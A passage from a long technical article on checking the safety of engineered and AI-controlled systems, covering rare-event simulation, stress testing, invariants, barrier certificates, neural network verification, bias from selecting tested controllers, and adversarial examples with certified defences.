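| Threshold in an eight-reaction network | about 1.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 minutes | – | – | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ ± 5 × 10⁻⁸ | at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

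Three tools estimated a probability of about one in a billion to within a few per cent after a minute, which is strong evidence that rarity alone does not make simulation fail. DFTRES had by far the narrowest interval. But on the second property of the same model, its answer was about seven times too low and its interval excluded the true value, even after 30 minutes. Its method suits failures that the model can reach in a few improbable steps, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found it much better on fault trees than on queues. A user who ran all three tools would have had reason to doubt the answer, because DFTRES disagreed with the other two.

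The result for the eight-reaction network is harder to judge. The interval from modes excludes the reference value, and the estimate moved further from that value as the running time grew. But the reference value is also a statistical estimate, so either figure could be wrong.

The published results also make the tools look more accurate than they would be in practice. Each tool could run with default or custom settings, and when the two answers differed by 15% or more, the report gives the one closer to the known value. An engineer who does not know the true value cannot tell which answer is closer.

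Ragtimer's results show that a sound method can be uninformative. For the six-reaction network, its lower bound was correct but about 60 billion times smaller than the real probability, because the part of the model it explored contained almost none of the ways to reach the threshold. A lower bound on a failure probability can show that a system is too dangerous, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound, which must also account for the unexplored part of the model.

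### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

In falsification, an optimiser searches for one behaviour that breaks the specification. It scores how close each simulated run came to failure, for example by the smallest distance between two vehicles, then adjusts the disturbances to bring the next run closer to failure, until it finds a counterexample. Researchers compare falsification tools by how often they succeed and how many simulations they need. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the tools in a 2024 competition had similar success rates but differed considerably in the number of simulations.

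A counterexample alone does not show how probable failure is. Adaptive stress testing partly addresses this by searching for the most likely path to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, chooses the disturbances at each step. Each disturbance lowers its reward by −log(probability), and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The agent therefore maximises its reward by causing a failure with the most probable disturbances it can find.

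For the drone, the most likely path to a collision is four dropouts in the first four steps, which has a probability of 10⁻¹². The total probability of a collision is about a thousand times higher, because the four dropouts can begin at any of 997 steps. Even a perfect stress test would therefore give the engineer a useful example of a collision but a poor estimate of how often collisions happen.

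A recent test on a commercial system shows how effective the search can be. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) added noise to a self-driving truck's estimate of the position of a vehicle cutting into its lane. They found no collisions in 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, that result only bounds the collision probability below 0.0015. After training on 1,000 episodes, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the least safe 30% of its samples, caused collisions in nine of 300 runs.

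The agent chose the noise, so the 94.6% is not an estimate of how often the truck would crash. The agent's collisions required much less probable noise than the second method's did, and they tended to follow a single pattern. Warner and colleagues classed four of the second method's nine collisions as physically unavoidable, given the truck's brakes, and the other five as failures of the planner, the software that decides how to drive. Engineers can fix those five failures without knowing how probable they are.

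Researchers have had similar success with learned planners. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes altered traffic scenes in which another vehicle endangers the planner but a collision is still avoidable. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in these scenes than in the originals. The increase helps locate the planners' weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail on the road, because the altered scenes weren't sampled from a distribution of real traffic.

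Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing for automated driving, said their teams already use techniques similar to splitting. They saw the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

### Failures with no warning signs

All of these methods need a signal that a run is getting closer to failure. Koren and Kochenderfer removed that signal in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). Their agent controlled a pedestrian at a crossing and the noise in a car's sensors. When its reward included the distance between car and pedestrian, all three search algorithms they tried found collisions. In a harder scenario without the distance, one of the three found none. When they also doubled the number of steps, only go-explore still found any. It stores the situations it has reached and returns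 to them, much as splitting does.

The extreme case is a system that fails on one input out of 2⁶⁴ and behaves normally on all the others. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that when a search can only try inputs and see the results, even the best strategy needs (S + 1)/2 attempts on average to find one such input among S. For 2⁶⁴ inputs, that is about 9 × 10¹⁸ attempts, or 2,900 years at 100 million a second. Importance sampling cannot help, because nobody knows which input to make more likely.

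A small amount of feedback makes the trigger much easier to find. A tester who can see how many of its eight bytes are correct so far can guess one byte at a time and needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) describes testing tools that, for this reason, track the progress of a comparison.

Analyzing the code can make the search unnecessary. Symbolic execution represents the input as an unknown and works out which values lead down each path. If a program fails when its input equals a stored constant, this method can solve for that input at once. In *SysFuSS* (2026), random changes to the inputs of a firmware program stopped making progress after eight hours, when they had reached about 60% of its branches. With symbolic execution added, coverage reached 80% within 36 hours. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog*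 (2022) cautions that the technique works well on fairly simple programs, but that the number of paths grows too fast in large ones. Symbolic execution can also fail on a short program that compares a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored value, because the solver would have to break the hash to find the trigger or prove that there is none.

Language models present a similar difficulty. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the chance that small models would produce particular words or word fragments, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With about 65,000 model calls per estimate, importance sampling did much better than plain sampling. But they expect it to fail when inputs that cause the output are hard to find, so they also tried a method that needs no example of the output. It fits a probability distribution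 to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare output. This method beat plain sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling, and it gives an estimate rather than a bound.

### When rarity favours proof

If inputs are uniformly random, a failure triggered by only one of 2⁶⁴ inputs has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which hardly matters to someone who requires a failure probability below one in a billion. It does matter if an attacker can choose the input, or if the modeller gave the input no probability distribution because none could be justified. The specification then has to hold for every input, which a proof can establish but a search that finds no failures cannot.

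Proof also has an advantage when a failure is probable enough to matter but gives no warning and is too rare to show up in as many plain runs as the engineer can do. If each run takes a minute, ruling out a failure that occurs once in 100 million runs would take centuries on one machine, and steering the runs cannot shorten this if nobody knows where to steer them. The drone's battery fault presents the same problem as long as nobody thinks to look for it, but a proof would have to cover it because it is in the model.

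A proof may not be feasible, however. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that exhaustive model checking takes longer when a model has more states, though not when failures are rarer. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, note that complex models can be too hard to analyse for a proof to cover every path. Steered simulation may then be the best evidence available, even though it can miss a route to failure.

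An engineer who relies on steering should therefore check whether every failure has to pass through the chosen levels. For the original drone, every failure does, because the transition table has only one way into the collision state, from three consecutive dropouts. Checking the table to confirm that there are no other ways in is itself a small proof.

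## Proving that no state of the model fails

The drone's transition table has only five rows, so checking it for other ways into the collision state takes a minute. Most models allow far too many behaviours to check by hand, but a proof still has to cover them all. It can do this by trying every case, by finding a statement that stays true after every step, or by constructing a set that contains everything that could happen.

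### Trying every case

Suppose the drone's sensor never fails by itself, but someone on the ground can jam it during at most three steps of each 1,000-step mission. The choice of jammed steps then determines everything that happens in the mission. There are 166,667,501 ways to choose up to three of the 1,000 steps, so a computer that simulates 100 million steps a second can simulate every possible mission in about 28 minutes. None of them ends in a collision, which proves that the drone never collides in this model, because the simulations cover every case.

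Running the same number of randomly drawn missions would take just as long but prove much less, because some missions would repeat and about 37% of the possible ones would never be drawn.

Faster computers have made this method practical for larger problems. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs of inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier would have taken more than 10,000 years in 1970. At 100 million pairs a second, it would take 5.7 years on one machine, or about two days on 1,000. A multiplier for 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ pairs, which is still far too many to test.

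A model checker tracks states instead of histories. Two missions that reach the same state have the same possible futures, so the program needs to explore those futures only once. The jammed drone's state consists of the number of jammed steps the opponent has used and the current number of consecutive dropouts. Only ten combinations are possible, and a program that follows every move from each of them covers all 166 million missions, as well as longer ones.

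### Invariants

An inductive invariant is a statement that is true in the starting state and stays true after every possible step. It therefore holds in every state the model can reach, however long the run. If the statement also rules out failure, this proves that no reachable state fails.

For the jammed drone, a suitable invariant is that the number of dropouts in a row never exceeds the number of jammed steps so far. Both numbers start at zero. A jammed step raises both by one, and a normal step resets the dropout count to zero. The jammer can jam only three steps, so four dropouts in a row cannot happen. This argument doesn't require listing any states and works equally well for a jammer that can jam 300 steps and a drone that can fly through 300 dropouts.

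Katoen's three processes, once repaired, have the invariant that x lies between 0 and 200. One process adds 1 only when x is below 200, another subtracts 1 only when x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0. If the upper limit were two billion, this proof would still have three lines, but a model checker that stores each state would need far more memory.

Finding the invariant is usually the hard part, because a statement can be true of every state the program reaches and still fail this test. Suppose the processes added and subtracted 2 instead of 1, starting from 0. Then x would still never exceed 200, but the proof would fail at x = 199, because the next step could give 201. Since x is always even, the program never reaches 199. Once the engineer adds "x is even" to the invariant, the proof succeeds.

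### A certificate for the drone's collision probability

In the original drone model, the sensor drops out with probability p = 0.001 at each step, so a collision is possible and no invariant can exclude it. The engineer can instead use a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state a number reflecting how close it is to a collision, with a limit on how fast that number can rise on average.

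*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) gives a theorem that bounds the probability of failure. A barrier certificate assigns each state a number that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state and is at most γ in every starting state. From any state, the expected value of this number may rise by at most c in one step. If these conditions hold, the probability of failure within T steps is at most γ + cT.

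For the drone, the following values work:

| Dropouts in a row | Value | Expected value one step later | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | p × p³ = p⁴ | p⁴ |
| 1 | p³ | p × p² = p³ | 0 |
| 2 | p² | p × p = p² | 0 |
| 3 | p | p × 1 = p | 0 |
| 4 (collision) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A recovery adds nothing to the third column, because it returns the drone to the state with value 0. Every mission starts in that state, so γ is 0, and c is p⁴, or 10⁻¹². After 1,000 steps, the average value over all missions is at most 1,000 × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹. Each mission that collided has value 1 and no mission has a value below 0, so the fraction of missions that collide is at most one in a billion.

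A computer can also calculate the collision probability directly. It starts with probability 1 on zero dropouts and updates the probabilities of the five states 1,000 times, which gives 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁰. The certificate's bound is 0.4% higher, mostly because it also counts series of dropouts that the end of the mission cuts short. The direct calculation is itself a proof if the program controls its rounding errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the model checker Storm can avoid these errors by calculating with exact fractions.

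If the requirement is at most one collision in a billion missions, this drone meets it by a margin of 0.4%. Collision-free simulation runs would very probably fail to show this, but the proof shows it with five multiplications.

The values in the table may look like a lucky guess, but the engineer can find them by repairing a bad certificate. She starts by giving 0 to every state except the collision, looks for the state with the largest expected rise and increases its value just enough to remove that rise:

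| Values for 0, 1, 2 and 3 dropouts | Largest expected rise | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10⁻³, from three dropouts | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, p | 10⁻⁶, from two dropouts | 10⁻³ |
| 0, 0, p², p | 10⁻⁹, from one dropout | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0, p³, p², p | 10⁻¹², from zero dropouts | 10⁻⁹ |

All four bounds are correct, but the first is useless. As *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains, a certificate of this kind gives an upper bound on the failure probability that a full step-by-step calculation would find. The bound can be far above that probability, so a high bound may reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous system.

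Earlier certificates covered unlimited time and did not allow the expected value to rise, a condition that *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) still uses. They would not help here, because a drone that flies forever is certain to collide eventually. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), the idea of allowing a small, controlled rise came from research on finite missions.

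### Continuous motion and neural controllers

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can list all its states. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give an example where an invariant covers them all. A car drives straight towards an obstacle. Its controller chooses between accelerating and braking at least once every T seconds, and an unknown but bounded disturbance raises or lowers the acceleration.

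The invariant is that the gap to the obstacle stays larger than the stopping distance under the worst disturbance. This distance is v²/(2(B − d)), where v is the car's speed, B is the deceleration from braking and d is the largest disturbance. At 20 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and d = 1 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. While the car brakes, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap, so the invariant holds. The controller may accelerate only if the gap will still be large enough at its next decision. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the controller decides every tenth of a second, the current gap must be 43.2 metres.

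The gap minus the stopping distance is a barrier function. It starts above zero, no permitted motion can bring it down to zero, and it would be zero or negative in a crash. The proof assigns no probability to the disturbances. Fulton and Platzer argue that, unless a probabilistic answer is good enough, a disturbance that occurs only 5% of the time cannot safely be ignored, because it may still occur during a long drive.

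When nobody can find a barrier function, a computer can work forwards from the starting states. It puts them all in a box, calculates a second box that contains every state the system could reach in one step, and repeats this until the end of the mission. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. The boxes are usually over-approximations, meaning that they also contain states the system can never reach.

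These extra states accumulate from step to step. If a system turns a square region by 45 degrees at each step, and we enclose each result in an upright box, the box's area doubles every time. After ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the true region, which hasn't grown. Simple methods also add states because they don't track how quantities depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, such a method puts x − x between −1 and 1. Splitting the range into ten equal pieces and treating each separately narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1, but takes ten times as much computation.

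Verifiers for neural networks rely heavily on such splitting. Many networks consist of simple units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. When the verifier can't determine which case applies, it can either enclose both with straight lines or split the problem in two. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combined this technique with enclosures of the physical motion to verify networks that control aircraft and vehicles.

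They tested it on 12 standard problems with at most 12 state variables and 50 time steps. In four problems the specification was false, and the tool only had to compute the reachable sets. It proved six of the other eight. None of the six tools in the comparison could prove the remaining two, a quadrotor with 12 variables and a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables isn't the only difficulty. For one small wheeled vehicle, the fastest tool took 13 seconds and the slowest successful one took about four and a half hours.

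### An opponent in the model

Nondeterminism is easiest to understand as an opponent who makes every choice to which the model assigns no probability. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a virus in a computer network. If the virus spreads at random, an analyst can calculate the chance that it reaches a particular machine. But if the virus chooses its next target, it may be almost certain to reach some machines, and the random model would not show this. The analyst therefore needs to find the highest probability of reaching that machine under any strategy.

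If the drone's jammer can jam four steps instead of three, a model checker that explores the moves in order finds a collision once it looks four steps ahead. A simulator that places the four jammed steps at random has 41,417,124,750 possible placements, and only 997 of them put all four in a row, so it would hit a collision about once in 41.5 million missions. Its estimate of the risk would be meaningless against an opponent who can choose one of the 997.

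Chance and choice can also occur together. Suppose the sensor drops out with its usual probability of 0.001, and the jammer can force one additional dropout per mission. If the jammer picks a step at random, the collision probability is about five in a billion. If the jammer instead watches the sensor, waits for three dropouts in a row and then forces the fourth, the probability rises to almost one in a million, 200 times as high.

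To prove that no jammer can succeed with a probability above one in a million, the engineer can extend the certificate. After the jammer has used the forced dropout, the old values apply. Before that, states with zero, one, two and three dropouts in a row get the values 0, p², p and 1. She checks each state twice, once for a jammer who acts and once for a jammer who waits. The expected value never rises by more than p³, or 10⁻⁹, per step, so the bound for 1,000 steps is 10⁻⁶. This bound covers every strategy, including ones that depend on the entire history of the mission.

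### Sampling the opponent's strategies

A simulator can also look for good strategies for the opponent. In lightweight strategy sampling, the program gives each strategy a number. Whenever the opponent has a choice, the program feeds this number and the current state into a hash function, whose output is unpredictable but always the same for the same input. The output selects the move. An opponent following one strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the program needs to store only the strategy's number. The program simulates many strategies and keeps the most damaging.

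Testing random strategies can work far better than testing random moves. If the four-step jammer's strategy depends only on the number of dropouts in a row, it consists of four yes-or-no choices. One in 16 of these strategies causes a collision, compared with one random placement in 41.5 million. The number of attempts needed depends on how common the damaging strategies are, as D'Argenio and colleagues pointed out in 2014. If the only dangerous strategy has to make 30 particular yes-or-no choices, a random strategy matches it about once in a billion attempts.

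The worst strategy found gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability, subject to the usual statistical error. A safety claim needs an upper bound. Sampling cannot provide one in finite time because it may always have missed a strategy that fails more often, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)*. Their program identifies strategies by 32-bit numbers, so it can try at most about four billion, fewer than many models contain. *Digging for Decision Trees* (2024) calls such methods best-effort and describes finding the optimal strategy by experiment as infeasible in any sensible model.

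Compared with this gap, testing many strategies weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly. An engineer who tests 1,000 strategies can divide the 5% error rate equally among them. If each strategy completes N runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability is 9.9/N instead of 3/N, but strategies that weren't tested have no bound.

According to the 2025 paper by D'Argenio and colleagues, many tools resolve a model's open choices at random without the user asking them to. Anyone who receives a simulation record for a model with open choices should therefore ask how the simulator made those choices.

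### What a proof costs

Methods that store every state run into state explosion, where the number of states multiplies with each added component. The drone with a position and a battery had 500 million states, which would take 8 gigabytes to store at 16 bytes each. Two such drones in the same airspace have 2.5 × 10¹⁷ combined states, which would take 4 billion gigabytes.

The tools are dependable within these limits. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how well the tools could build the complete state space of 229 benchmark models on a computer with 16 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. For 25 models, every tool either failed to finish within 30 minutes or did not support the model. The best tool built 202 of the other 204. Using several cores made one tool about nine times faster, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, which grows in proportion to the number of states. Researchers collected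 these models to test such tools, so an engineer's own simulator may well be much harder for them to handle.

Invariants and barrier functions avoid the explosion in the number of states, but someone has to find them. Fulton and Platzer point out that the general problem for programs that control physical motion is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Developers therefore have to combine automatic search with manual work.

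The annual VNN-COMP competition, which tests tools for verifying neural networks, has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved that the required property held in 1,982 of 3,373 cases and found counterexamples in 1,182, leaving about 6% undecided. The organisers' deliberately simple baseline tool settled 46%.

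These figures depend on the questions being verified. Many concern only whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image very close to a particular one, for instance when each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the vision transformers had fewer than 80,000, because their proposers had cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible. In one benchmark, as in the proofs for the drone and the car, a certificate had to hold throughout a bounded state space. The networks in that benchmark had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems had two to six state variables.

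More time does not always produce an answer. Ladner and colleagues also describe a test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It left 5% of the questions undecided overall and 14% for the hardest network. An "unknown" verdict does not mean that the system is unsafe, but it gives the engineer no assurance that the system is safe.

### Reading an offered proof

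A regulator who receives a proof should be able to fill in a short table like this one for the drone:

| Question | Answer for the drone's certificate |
|---|---|
| Which statement does it prove? | A drone that starts with zero dropouts collides within 1,000 steps with probability at most one in a billion |
| About which model? | The transition table with five states |
| Under which assumptions? | Dropouts are independent and have probability 0.001, and nothing else causes a collision |
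| Who or what checked it? | Anyone who can do five multiplications |
| What must the reader trust? | The theorem, the arithmetic, and that the table describes the drone |

The exact statement matters because people use the word "guarantee" loosely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) accepts proofs and sound bounds, as well as estimates of a bound that become correct only as computing time grows.

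The model in the proof may also differ from the one the reader has in mind. The equations in the 12 control problems above describe continuous motion, but Akinwande and colleagues replaced them with an approximation that moves in fixed time steps. Their proofs cover only the approximation at those steps, so they don't rule out a collision between two steps or one that occurs only in the original equations.

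Computer arithmetic creates a similar gap because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in double precision, where adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, but subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. A network that runs on different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, so its output may differ from the one in the proof. Some verifiers allow for rounding, and it is worth checking whether the one in question does.

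Assumptions can fail after the proof is finished. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee for the car holds only while their equations describe its motion accurately. They therefore derive a monitor from the proof. The monitor is a formula the car evaluates as it drives to check whether its latest movement fits the model. A cautious monitor may raise false alarms, and the developer has to weigh these against the protection it gives.

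A tool's result is easier to trust if it comes with a certificate that the property holds. The drone's values 0, p³, p², p and 1 are such a certificate. Even if an unreliable program had guessed them, the reader could still verify them, because the check is short and independent of the search. Without a certificate, the reader has to trust the entire search program.

The results of the 2026 competition are a reason for caution. The organisers counted incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, and an unfinished tool had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The count may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. To catch more errors, two benchmarks contain questions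 with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples.

One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when samples and an optimiser have found no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but someone who saw only the verdict could mistake it for a proof. Another entrant, Vibecheck, came second with code that an AI model had written over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. That record is encouraging, but it has the same limits as any other test record. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to be required to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

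### What a failed attempt teaches

The point where a proof fails is often informative. In Katoen's original program, the engineer might try to prove that x always lies between 0 and 200. The proof fails for the state where x is 0 and the subtracting process has already passed its test, so the engineer has to check whether the program can reach that state. It can, through the badly timed reset, so the failed step leads the engineer to the bug. In the version that counts in twos, the proof fails at x = 199, but the program can't reach that value, so the engineer needs a stronger invariant rather than a repair to the program.

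Over-approximation can produce counterexamples that don't exist in the original model. Suppose an engineer simplifies the drone with the three-step jammer by merging the states with two and three dropouts. From the merged state, another dropout may lead to a collision, so the simplified model allows a collision after only three jammed steps. When she replays those steps in the original model, the drone ends with three dropouts in a row and keeps flying. The replay shows that the counterexample came from merging those two states, so she has to separate them before trying again.

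A proof attempt that runs out of time can still narrow the search for failures. If the verifier splits the starting states into pieces, it may prove most of the pieces safe before it stops. The engineer can then concentrate her simulation runs on the remaining pieces, because any failure in the model must start in one of them.

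## Checking a system that was selected or trained to pass

A confidence bound assumes that the developer chose the system before seeing its test results. If she instead keeps the version with the best record, or lets a training program adjust a controller until it passes, the usual formulas for runs without failures can put the bound on the failure rate far too low. Neither practice weakens a proof about the finished controller.

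### The best of a hundred controllers

Suppose 100 controllers each fail on average once in 1,000 missions. The probability that a given controller completes 3,000 missions without failing is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so 3,000 clean runs rule out this failure rate at about 95% confidence for a controller picked in advance. But an engineer who tests all 100 can expect about five clean records, and has about a 0.994 chance of finding at least one controller whose record seems to rule out its true failure rate.

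How misleading the record is depends on the other controllers in the pool. If one of the 100 never fails and the other 99 fail once in 1,000 missions, a controller picked at random from those with clean records will be one that can fail about 80% of the time. If ten never fail and the other 90 fail at the same rate, this drops to about 30%. The engineer doesn't normally know how many of the controllers never fail.

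Now suppose she gives each controller to a verifier and keeps one for which it finds a proof. The proof depends only on the controller, the world model and the specification, so it would be equally valid if she had tried a million controllers first. Each statistical test can produce a false pass with a probability of up to 5%, so running 100 tests can make at least one false pass much more likely, whereas a sound verifier never produces one.

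### Fresh runs and corrected bounds

Drawing new runs after choosing the controller repairs a simulation record with the least computation. If the chosen controller completes 3,000 new missions without a failure, the original bound applies again, because the engineer fixed the controller before the simulator drew those missions. The new runs raise the total from 300,000 simulated missions to 303,000. If the controller fails and she moves on to the next one with a clean record, she is selecting again. If five controllers have clean records, she can allow for this by requiring about 4,600 new runs without a failure from whichever one she keeps.

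She can also correct the bound without fresh runs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of K bad controllers passes is at most the sum of their individual chances. If she divides the error rate δ equally among the K candidates, each needs ln(K/δ)/p clean runs to exclude a failure probability p. For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, that is about 7,600 runs each for 100 candidates and 16,800 each for a million. The number of runs per candidate therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, provided the controllers were written before the tests. All the candidates can fly the same missions, since the union bound doesn't require their results to be independent.

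The total computing time still grows with the number of candidates. Testing a million controllers on 16,800 missions each takes 16.8 billion missions, or about two days at 100 million steps a second.

### Reusing the same scenarios

The logarithmic correction fails if the engineer uses the test results to write the next version of the controller. Suppose she keeps a fixed library of 3,000 scenarios, changes the controller after seeing which ones it failed, and tests it on the same library again. In the worst case, a training program could just store a correct response to each scenario, and the controller would then pass every test but might fail on every new mission.

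*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to measure how much feedback from the library weakens the test. If everything the engineer learned from the library fits in k bits, she could have produced at most 2ᵏ different controllers. Applying the union bound to all of them adds ln(2)/p clean runs to the number she needs for each bit of feedback, or about 693 runs per bit when p = 0.001.

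| How the engineer arrived at the controller | Clean runs needed to exclude a failure probability of 0.001, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Chose it before testing | 3,000 |
| Kept one of 100 versions written before the tests | 7,600 |
| Wrote up to 100 versions in turn, learned only whether each passed, and stopped at the first pass | 7,600 |
| Kept one of a million versions written before the tests | 16,800 |
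| Revised it using 100 yes-or-no answers from the tests | 72,300 |
| Trained it on the same scenarios, with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each | 11.1 million |

The correction in the third row is small because the engineer sees only a series of failures followed by one pass, and only 100 such series are possible. If she instead sees the result of every scenario in the library, no library is large enough to meet the corrected requirement, because each added scenario contributes one clean run but also gives her one more bit of feedback, which raises the requirement by 693 runs.

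The last row avoids the problem because it covers all 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ controllers that the parameters can express, no matter how the training program found the final one. The drone's simulator could do the required 11.1 million runs in about two minutes, but a simulator that takes a minute per run would need 21 years. A network with 138 million parameters, each the same size as the drone controller's, would need about 1.5 trillion runs. These are worst-case figures, and many trained systems do much better on new scenarios than the figures guarantee.

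Dwork and colleagues also describe a program, Thresholdout, that controls the developer's access to the reserved test data. When results on the training data and the reserved data agree, it reports only that they do. When they disagree, it returns a number with random noise added. With n reserved examples, it can answer a number of questions exponential in n if the developer overfits at most about n² times.

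An engineer with a simulator rarely needs such an elaborate method, because she can draw fresh runs for each new version. Reusing scenarios is a more serious problem when they are scarce, as recordings of real near-accidents are, or when a team tests every release on the same library.

### An opponent who moves after the tests

Fresh simulation runs do not help against an opponent who chooses the conditions in deployment, such as the jammer who waits for three dropouts in a row. A proven bound that holds for every state also holds for the state the jammer chooses, while an average over random jamming gives little information about that state.

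Research on image classifiers provides evidence of how much this matters. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it with an optimiser that follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, whose developers had argued from tests, without proof, that they resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example with a processing step that has no usable derivative. The harmful images still existed, but the standard attacks couldn't find them.

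Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the developers' limits on image changes. One of their methods applies to defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Since the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. On their own, six defences had an accuracy between 0 and 9% under the new attacks, and the seventh had 55%.

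Empirical defences do not always fail. One of the other two defences trained the network on attacks that an optimiser generated during training, and its claims held up, with an accuracy of 47% under attack. Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test is too weak. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so a lower success rate suggests a fault in the attack. The same check works for a falsification tool. If the tool can't crash a drone whose sensor it may switch off at will, its failure to crash the real design is little evidence that the design is safe.

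The study left out two defences with provable security claims, so it does not directly compare tested defences with proved ones. But a correct certificate rules out every attack that stays within the changes it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### What certified classifiers guarantee

One kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit K on how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the answer. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it may be far larger than necessary. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of about a million, so with a score of 1, the answer is certified only for input changes smaller than about a millionth.

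Researchers therefore design layers with a constant of 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to 8%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and provably still classifies the same way after any change to the image up to a given size.

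Another method, randomised smoothing, combines sampling with a theorem. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least q, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(q) can alter the winning label, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

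Suppose σ is 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label. By the rule of three, q is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence, which certifies all changes up to a size of about 1.37. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to about 2.0. The theorem extends a sampled average to every small change, including one an opponent picks, but an unlucky sample can still make the certificate wrong. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently perform best when size is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

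The certified changes are small by this measure. In a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, with values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 1/255 is a change of size 1.5, so a certificate for size 1 doesn't cover it. The certificate also doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or show that the original label was right.

### When the adversary is better than the testers

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is likely to be inadequate where people or other AI systems actively try to break a system's safety measures. Without a strong guarantee, an adversary may be "more competent at finding dangerous inputs" than the testers. They cite ChatGPT, whose safety measures users got around within a day of its release, even though testers had evaluated it for several months.

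Adversaries can find dangerous inputs that the testers missed by trying more inputs, even if they are no cleverer than the testers. If one input in a million is dangerous, testers who try 100,000 random inputs have about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. If a million users then try ten random inputs each, at least one user will almost certainly find one.

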